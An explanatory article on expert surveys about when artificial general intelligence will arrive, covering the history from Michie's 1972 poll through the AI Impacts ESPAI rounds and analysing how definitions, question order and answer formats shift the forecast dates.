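# Expert and public opinion surveys on artificial general intelligence

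## What do surveys about AGI ask, and how did they begin?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers have surveyed one another since 1972 about when such machines will arrive and what will follow, and pollsters have put similar questions to the public since about 2018. The surveys vary widely in rigor and in size, from a couple of dozen people at a conference to thousands of published scientists, and few cover exactly the same kind of machine.

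Surveys about AGI ask three kinds of questions. Forecast questions ask when something will happen or how likely it is, such as the year by which AGI has an even chance of existing. Evaluation questions ask whether the outcome would be good or bad. Preference questions ask what people want done, such as whether governments should ban some kind of system or fund more safety research. Somebody may expect AGI by 2035, dread it and still oppose a ban, so evidence that people expect AGI soon doesn't show that they want it. Some questions mix these kinds. A respondent who estimates the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome is making a forecast that depends on what they count as bad.

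### What counts as AGI

A survey question about when AGI will arrive must specify an event that could have a date, because the term "AGI" does not identify one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to settle claims about AGI, notes that a review about two decades earlier had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence. The phrase "human-level" does not help much, because people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues. There is also no agreed list of tasks for comparing people with a machine, or agreed way to combine the scores.

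Survey organisers therefore define their own thresholds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey by the research group AI Impacts. ESPAI also asked about HLMI, but defined it differently, and asked about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, gives a differently worded threshold for AGI itself.

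| Source | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Grace and colleagues | FAOL | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
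| Sarma and colleagues | AGI | Systems can do "most economically valuable work at or above human level" across many domains |

These definitions differ widely. "Most professions" allows for many that machines still cannot do, whereas "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. Matching a typical person is easier than beating the people who do a job professionally, and a brilliant but expensive system would fail any test that includes cost. The first HLMI in the table is thus much easier to achieve than the second, so comparing the two surveys' dates does not show how opinion has changed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as human-level AI, which it distinguishes from economically valuable AI and measures with a collection of tasks, including general knowledge. A system might do well on such tasks and still be unable to do a job.

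Sarma and colleagues think much of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions, but they add that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Who answers, and what happens to the answers

A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who reply. If a pollster writes to 500 researchers and 100 answer, the rate is 20%. A low rate skews the results only when the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, which statisticians call non-response bias. For example, if researchers who find the idea of AGI silly delete the invitation, the remaining answers will make the field look more convinced of AGI than it is.

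How the pollster finds people also matters. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a polling firm draws home addresses at random from a national postal list. The firm can then calculate how far off the result might be by chance alone. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, such as people who have signed up on a website to fill in questionnaires for small payments. The firm has to adjust their results, and the adjustment may not account for whatever made these people sign up. In most surveys of AI researchers, the organisers instead write to everyone on a list, such as the people who attended a conference, and use the replies they get.

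Survey organisers then have to summarise the answers. Suppose five experts name the years 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2300. The median, or middle answer, is 2040. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 2091, because the one distant answer raises it by about half a century. Questions about AGI attract many distant answers, so the early surveys led with medians.

Survey results can also shift because of framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. For example, patients accept an operation more readily if the doctor says that 90 in 100 survive it than that 10 in 100 die.

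Knowing about AI may not make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill. Some surveys therefore include superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, for example about elections or ceasefires. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey begun in 2025, includes both superforecasters and experts.

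### Michie's poll of 1972

The first known survey about AGI took place in June 1972 at a conference on Lake Como funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, met nine others there to discuss the social implications of their research. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), drawing on the conference archives, reports that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. The questionnaire asked when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. It also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay as it was, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

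Michie afterwards sent the same survey to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. How he chose them is unclear. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short summary of the poll, notes that the published article gives very little detail about method. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) acknowledged that there was no objective basis for prediction and that, for the time being, one could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

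On timing, 27% expected adult-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took these figures from a clearer table that other researchers had printed in 1973. Müller and Bostrom reprint different numbers (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25) under the heading "Percentage", but these are probably head counts, because they add up to 62, almost exactly the number of people who answered.

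The median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys up to that time had put AGI thirty to forty years from the survey date. The form offered only about five options, so somebody with thirty-five years in mind may have ticked fifty. Even so, the poll conflicts with the common idea that early AI researchers always expected success within twenty years. Some did, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. But Muehlhauser finds that the best-known predictions of the period come from a few prominent optimists, and that others in and around the field were unpersuaded.

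Michie summarized the answers to the take-over question only in words. About half of those who replied thought the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected intelligent machines to enrich human culture. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were, which Muehlhauser regrets, so an answer of fifty years could have been a firm belief or a guess.

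### From 2006 to 2011

Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey of this sort until 2005. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, used wireless voting devices to ask the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". A year later the futurist Bruce Klein asked on the web when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He got 888 answers, most of which fell within the next 50 years. The gap is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI between the two polls. The Dartmouth audience included many established academics, most of whom did not work on general AI, while Klein's respondents had come across an online poll about superhuman machines and chosen to answer it.

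Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel took more trouble over the questions. They adapted their questionnaire from several earlier expert elicitations, in particular one that climate researchers had used for judgments about aerosols, and put it to 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on general AI held in Washington in March 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe four milestones:

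- passing the Turing test, that is, holding a conversation in which people take the machine for a person
- matching a third-grade pupil at problem-solving
- doing Nobel-quality science
- going beyond the human level altogether

Respondents gave a best estimate for each milestone, along with the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of being reached. This improved on Michie's single tick because it distinguished people who were sure of 2040 from those who chose 2040 but thought it might take a century. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median years for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median years for a 50% chance of the other milestones were 2030 for the third-grade pupil and 2045 for the Nobel-quality scientist.

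The respondents disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. One thought prize-winning science would be easier for a machine than passing as human in conversation, since passing would also require it to hide its mental superiority. When participants asked what the Turing test involved, the organisers told them to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might fool someone for five minutes.

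The survey also asked for the probability of an outcome "negative to humanity" if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put it above 60% whoever built the machine. Others thought the builder made a large difference, but disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) concludes that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration. This is reasonable as a claim about what some specialists believed, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. People who go to an AGI conference have usually chosen the subject because they think AGI can be built, and AI Impacts suspects that they are highly selected for optimism. The group was also so small that replacing two or three respondents could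 have shifted the medians by years. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) had similar problems, with 35 respondents at another specialist conference. Their median dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150 at the three probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a small study of a self-selected group did not prove anything in particular.

### Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13

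Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to survey more than just enthusiasts. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they invited 549 people from four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Many in the Thessaloniki group were critical of large claims about AI.

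| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| Hundred most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
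| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 31% |

Respondents were instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, defined as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Across all groups, the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The means were much later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000.

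The medians look earlier than they otherwise might, partly because Müller and Bostrom left respondents who ticked "never" out of the averages. Only seven people did so for the 50% year, but 28, about one respondent in six, did for the 90% year. Counting them as later than any date would probably push the 90% median some way past 2075. The medians also reflect the large share of answers from the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170. The pooled 50% year is the same as theirs, while the other three groups were at 2048 or 2050. The paper's own summary, "around 2040-2050", is safer to quote.

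The 31% in the last column is the average probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share of respondents who expected one, which the paper does not report. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100 points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The two bad options received 13 and 18 points on average. The two groups with a theoretical bent or a commitment to AGI were much more pessimistic than the two more technical groups, giving "extremely bad" 18 and 24 points, compared with 6 and 8.

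Müller and Bostrom worried that the people who had not responded might hold different views from those who had. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same, they picked 28 at random from two of the groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Of the three who did, the two from the most-cited authors group expected HLMI sooner than their group's median and the one from the Thessaloniki group expected it later, but three people are too few to show whether non-respondents differed. Some sceptics may also have been put off by reading in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*.

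A short version of the paper came out in 2014 and the full one in 2016. A copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025 and is easy to mistake for a new survey, but its respondents answered more than nine years before the release of ChatGPT.

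## When do AI researchers expect human-level machines?

About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from specialist conferences. In 2016 AI Impacts began surveying people who publish machine-learning research, whether or not they had taken an interest in AGI. It has now run this survey, ESPAI, four times with nearly the same questionnaire, which makes it the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed.

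The newest round took place in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts released the results only in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates have moved earlier again. AI Impacts describes this on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, which cannot be right because the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

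In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. One question is not enough to judge how well researchers forecast in general, but this example shows how much happened between when the survey was conducted and when it was published. None of the 1,580 respondents had seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026 when they answered.

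### What an HLMI date means

For its strict definition of HLMI, AI Impacts tells respondents to exclude any task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Someone who answers 2047 may therefore expect people to still do most jobs that year, because firms have not yet bought the machines or the law forbids their use. Respondents must also assume that science continues without major disruption. Without that instruction, anyone who expects a world war or a long halt to AI research would presumably give a later date.

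Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points using the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that begin at the present and can stretch far into the future. They then average all the curves year by year and find the years in which the average reaches 10% and 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

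The aggregate forecast is easy to misread because averaging hides how much researchers disagree. If one researcher is 90% sure that HLMI will exist by 2047 and another gives it only a 10% chance, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are close to even. Similarly, an average of 10% by 2027 could mean that every researcher sees a one-in-ten chance, or that a tenth of them are certain of HLMI by then and the rest rule it out.

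Individual forecasts varied widely in both 2022 and 2023, more than the summary years suggest. Grace and colleagues' chart has a narrower band of uncertainty around the 2023 average than around the 2022 one, but they warn that this is because the larger sample let them estimate the average more precisely, not because researchers have come to agree.

### From 2061 to 2047

| Fieldwork | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait until the 50% date |
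|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

The respondent counts are for each survey as a whole. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people got the HLMI question, while 774 others got a question about occupations instead of tasks and gave a much later date, 2116. The HLMI years also combine answers given in two formats, one of which produces much earlier dates than the other.

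The 50% date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though AI had by then beaten the best human Go players and language models had learned to write passable essays. Because the date stayed almost the same, the expected wait became shorter, contrary to the common joke that human-level machines are always the same number of years away. If respondents in 2022 had still expected the 45-year wait of 2016, they would have given a date of 2067.

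The date moved thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. The wider pool of respondents does not seem to explain the shift. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 (NeurIPS and ICML, both large machine-learning meetings) and from six publication venues in 2023, but authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. The questions were also nearly identical. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had named years for set probabilities and got a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that if opinion had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand times.

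So researchers' opinion did shift, but the reason is less certain. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and 2023 also brought two widely signed open letters about AI risk and much government attention. Some respondents may have changed their forecasts because of what the new models could do, and others because of the change in mood around them. The survey can't separate these two effects.

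The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2025 to 2029, then back to 2027. The move to 2029 may have happened partly because 2025 was getting close. By the summer of 2022, giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 meant believing it might be less than three years away, and there were few signs of that.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and assumed progress would continue at the same speed. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the field covered half the distance in that time, the projection is ten more years. The median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly.

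That agreement is a little reassuring but shouldn't count for much. The projection ignores acceleration, and in 2023, 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. Correcting for this would make the projected date earlier. But the projection also covers one area at a time, and HLMI requires machines to reach human level in all of them, including the slowest, so correcting for that would make the date later. Nobody knows how large either error is.

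### A second survey, in 2019

Researchers other than the ESPAI team have asked a similar question. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues wrote in late 2019 to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do at present. This is somewhat easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI, because it allows for a few exceptions and does not require machines to be cheaper than workers.

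The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. This almost exactly matches ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds, even though the easier definition would suggest an earlier date. The researchers surveyed in 2019 may have been slightly more sceptical than those before and after them, but more likely, respondents don't read definitions closely enough for the word "almost" to affect their forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. AI Impacts compiles a new list of recent authors for each round of ESPAI, so a change between rounds can mean that people have changed their minds or that different people are answering. Surveying the same people again removes that ambiguity. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, despite the excitement about AI in those years. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so the safest reading is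 that three years of progress had not made these researchers expect HLMI any sooner. No comparable follow-up exists for the much larger change between 2022 and 2023.

### Earlier dates from researchers who studied in Asia

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, puts the 50% date 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 years away for the North American group. This 44-year gap, between people who publish at the same two conferences, is more than three times the change that made news in 2023.

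Technical knowledge can hardly explain the gap, because the two groups passed the same peer review and read much the same papers. Something else must be shaping the answers, perhaps general attitudes to technology or different ideas of what "every task" covers, but the surveys don't show what. The country of a respondent's first degree is also only a rough guide to where they grew up, and it doesn't show where they work now.

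Because of this gap, the aggregate date depends on who replies. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond in 2023 as researchers overall. A sample that represented them fully would have produced a slightly earlier date than 2047. The forecast would also move earlier if researchers trained in China wrote a growing share of conference papers, even if no one changed their mind.

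### Which tasks come first

HLMI is a distant and rather abstract target, so ESPAI also includes concrete tasks. The 2023 survey had 39, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if the lab chose to. Each respondent was given four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

Researchers' aggregate forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Several had at least an even chance by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. Other tasks in the ten-year group were folding laundry, writing a new song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by Taylor Swift, and beating novice players at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. The Atari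 task would require machines to learn from far less experience than they usually do.

Grace and colleagues needed a separate chart, with a scale running past 2100, for the four tasks that respondents expected to take longest: installing the wiring in a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem. All but the wiring are purely intellectual. Respondents evidently expected original research to be one of the last things machines would manage, well after household chores. Progress since then has not followed that order. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

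Of the 32 tasks that appeared in identical form in 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average change was only one year, which is odd given the thirteen-year change for HLMI. Tasks that were a few years off had less room to move, but the events of 2023 still seem to have changed researchers' forecasts for HLMI much more than their forecasts for individual tasks. Someone who saw ChatGPT as proof that a general method works might expect machines to master the last and hardest tasks much sooner, without changing their forecast for a task like laundry.

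Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 and three had earlier ones. This shift is partly an artefact. A respondent in 2016 could say that a task would take four years, giving a date of 2020, but every curve fitted to a 2023 answer has to start in 2023, so even a task that AI had already mastered gets a date in the future. AI Impacts kept the old tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI could already do them. The shift is therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about those tasks, especially since the same respondents' forecasts for HLMI had moved earlier.

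ESPAI also asked when machines would be able to do four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher. The expected dates for all four moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only the date for AI researchers was earlier than in 2016. That job matters most for what might happen next, because a machine that could do it could help to build its successor.

### Would progress then run away?

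In the 1960s, I. J. Good proposed that capable machines would set off an explosion of further progress, an idea now usually called an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked survey respondents how likely it was that a version of this argument is broadly correct. In that version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

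The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance", the band from 41% to 60%. A median doesn't show how answers were distributed, but the detailed figures for 2016 look more like a spread over the whole scale than a field of agnostics or two opposed camps. In that round, 12% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely and 21% about even, while half thought it unlikely (24%) or quite unlikely (26%).

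Two further questions supposed that HLMI had arrived and asked what would follow.

| After HLMI arrives | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

An even chance for the argument is compatible with a 20% chance of dramatic acceleration within two years, because the questions differ. The argument starts from AI systems that are already doing nearly all research, whereas HLMI only means that they could, and companies and laboratories might take years to hand the work over. The argument also allows up to five years, so a respondent could accept it and still think two years too short.

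Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. That is fair, but the 30-year estimates deserve as much attention as the two-year ones. The median respondent thought it more likely than not that within three decades of HLMI, AI would be vastly better than people at every profession, which is roughly what other writers call superintelligence. The typical respondent therefore expected AI to keep improving past human level, but slowly.

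These answers about what would follow HLMI have also been stable. The medians in 2023 were the same as in 2016, except that the 60% in the table had been 50%, even though researchers' forecast for HLMI itself moved fourteen years earlier over that period. Perhaps nothing in those seven years was relevant to the question, since no AI system in 2023 was doing most of anyone's research. Many respondents may also have thought little about it and used 20% and 80% simply to mean "probably not" and "probably".

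### A question about method

The survey result most often cited against early dates comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose conference is one of ESPAI's six venues. Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. News stories presented this as a rejection of the claim that AGI is near.

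However, the question is about a method and gives no date, so a researcher's answer does not show when they expect AGI. A researcher might think today's systems lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training, but expect someone to add it by 2030. She would answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon. A colleague who thinks scaling will eventually work, but that shortages of electricity and chips will delay AGI until 2070, would answer "likely".

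The 76% is also quite compatible with ESPAI. If scaling alone were enough, AGI would probably arrive early, because companies are already scaling as fast as they can pay for it. Researchers who doubted that scaling was enough would give HLMI a small chance in the next few years and a large one over several decades, allowing time for new ideas. The 2023 aggregate forecast fits this pattern, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

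The answers also depend heavily on what respondents took "current approaches" to include. A narrow reading covers only training ever larger models on ever more text. Todd, writing in March 2025, counted four sources of progress: training of this kind, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from trial and reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Someone who regarded the last three as new ideas could answer "unlikely" and still expect them to bring rapid progress, but a respondent who counted all four as current approaches would have to expect all of them to fall short before giving that answer. Two respondents could therefore expect the same progress from AI, yet only one of them be among the 76% who answered "unlikely".

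## Why do small changes of wording move expert answers by decades?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047, the date most people quote from the survey. During the same weeks, AI Impacts asked other researchers from the same list about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every job. Their combined forecast reached an even chance only in 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the 69-year gap must come from the questions.

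The dates below are from Grace and colleagues, and the question order is from the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Questions just before it in 2022 | None | Four named jobs, then a job likely to be among the last automated |
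| 50% date in 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 50% date in 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date in 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% date in 2023 | 2027 | 2037 |

The gap also runs in the wrong direction, since FAOL should arrive before HLMI or at the same time. Every job consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The reverse doesn't follow, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, pointed this out when the first round showed the same pattern.

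### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee reviews the possible explanations and finds none fully satisfactory, though some are much weaker than others.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, although its absence may have made the FAOL dates somewhat later. In 2023, researchers who were asked for probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 35% within 20 years, and FAOL only 12%. If the two events were really the same and only the fear of disruption separated the answers, FAOL would also have a 35% chance without a disruption. To lower that to 12% overall, researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption by 2043 at about two in three. With the median answers,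 30% and 2%, they would have to put it above 90%. Few researchers can have believed that, and the former employee doubts that most of them read the wording closely enough for the instruction to matter.

People may also have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. AI Impacts told both groups to consider only what was feasible, but "full automation of labor" sounds as if machines have already taken the jobs. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their RAND review, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment even though the question explicitly rules that out. If professional readers with the definition in front of them can misread it, some respondents with 15 minutes for the whole survey probably did too, though no one has measured how many.

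Some survey answers count against another possible explanation, that respondents thought of "tasks" as mental work and of "occupations" as including physical work, so that FAOL had to wait for better robots. Of the four jobs that AI Impacts named, respondents expected AI researcher, a desk job, to take longest to automate, and they placed it later than surgeon in both 2016 and 2023. When asked to suggest a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents in 2023 most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If they had been thinking mainly about the limits of robots, they would presumably have named more manual jobs.

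The questions before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Respondents had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then picked a particularly difficult job and estimated when machines could do it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median number of years until a 50% chance of automation: 10 for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 50 for AI researchers, 100 for the respondent's own choice of a late job and 90 for FAOL. The last two figures are close, which suggests that many people more or less reused the number they had just written down. Their order is also impossible, since machines can't do all jobs before they can do one of the last. Unless many people skipped one of the two questions, at least some respondents gave contradictory answers within a minute.

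The later date may still be the better estimate. Someone who has to name the hardest job before giving a date for all jobs may think more carefully than someone asked about "every task" with no preparation. On that view, the HLMI date is too early because respondents forgot about the hard cases.

But the order of the questions can't be the whole explanation either. In 2016 the median wait was 50 years for the job of AI researcher and 40 for HLMI. AI research consists of tasks, so it can't take longer to automate than all tasks together, yet respondents gave it a later date even before they were asked to think of a last job. They seem to have regarded an occupation as more than the tasks in it. A task might be narrow and clearly specified, such as writing a paper on a given question, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, supervise students and notice when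 a project has gone wrong. Grace made a similar point about mathematics in 2017, warning that the date for "math research" as a narrow task should be earlier than the date for a "math researcher".

The former employee also favours an explanation based on what people imagine a task to be, and suggests that those who got the HLMI question took as typical the four narrow tasks, most of them fairly easy, that they had first estimated dates for. That may be true of 2023, when AI Impacts changed the order of some questions. But it doesn't explain the 2022 gap, which was the largest of the three rounds at 104 years, because HLMI was in the first block of that year's questionnaire and the narrow tasks were in the fifth.

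My best interpretation is hard to prove with these data because AI Impacts changed the word "task", the preceding questions and the instruction about disruption at the same time.

The different meanings of "task" and "occupation" probably account for much of the gap, and the preceding questions for some of the rest. An experiment could separate the two effects, for example by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about the four jobs, or by asking the same people about both HLMI and FAOL. AI Impacts has kept the original wording so that it can compare each round with the last, but this means the gap reappears each time without its cause being settled.

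### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents by answer format. In the fixed-probabilities format, researchers get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. In the fixed-years format, they get three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of the event happening by each. For HLMI the last date is 40 years ahead, because of a mistake in the 2016 survey that AI Impacts has kept for consistency. Each person sees only one format throughout the survey.

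The two formats should produce the same forecast. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long until the probability reaches 50%. In practice, the first format, called fixed-years, gives later dates. In 2023 the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among people asked for probabilities, and after 17 years among people asked for years. The published wait of 24 years is a mixture of the two.

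The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete events. For the job of shop assistant, Adamczewski found that about 85% of those asked to name a year expected an even chance of automation by 2043, but only about half of those asked how likely automation was by 2043 gave a probability of 50% or more. Grace reports that AI Impacts saw the same pattern when it tested the questions before 2016 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so the effect isn't unique to AI researchers.

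Nobody has established the cause. One guess is that respondents take the dates on the form as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may treat this as the sensible range and spread the probability across it, while someone given an empty box has to come up with a number of years and may feel silly writing 80. Respondents can also easily write a small percentage for an event that seems strange without noticing what it implies about the date.

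The simple medians, with no curve-fitting, show both effects together.

| Round and question | Median wait for an even chance, when asked for years | Median probability within 20 years, when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI | 40 years | 10% |
| 2016, FAOL | 90 years | 0.01% |
| 2023, HLMI | 20 years | 30% |
| 2023, FAOL | 70 years | 2% |

In 2016, asking about jobs instead of tasks cut the median probability within 20 years by a factor of a thousand. Between 2016 and 2023, the median wait fell by 20 years for both HLMI and FAOL, so the gap between them stayed at 50 years. Whatever makes people give later dates for jobs seems to have had much the same effect in both rounds.

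Changes between survey rounds are therefore more trustworthy than the dates themselves. If the fixed-years format adds a decade or two in every round, and about half the respondents get it each time, the effect largely cancels out in a comparison of 2022 with 2023. The FAOL and HLMI dates both moved earlier between those rounds, FAOL by 48 years. Even the format that gave the later HLMI date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

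Comparisons with other surveys are riskier. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the closest match to their question is the 2016 survey's fixed-probabilities format alone. The median date in that format was 2057, four years earlier than the published 2061.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts cleans its survey data before combining respondents' answers into a single date. It corrects entries such as "2033" typed instead of "10 years", and it records "never" as a wait of 100 million years. It also discards answers in which the probability falls over time, since an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. About 200 people in 2023 gave at least one such answer.

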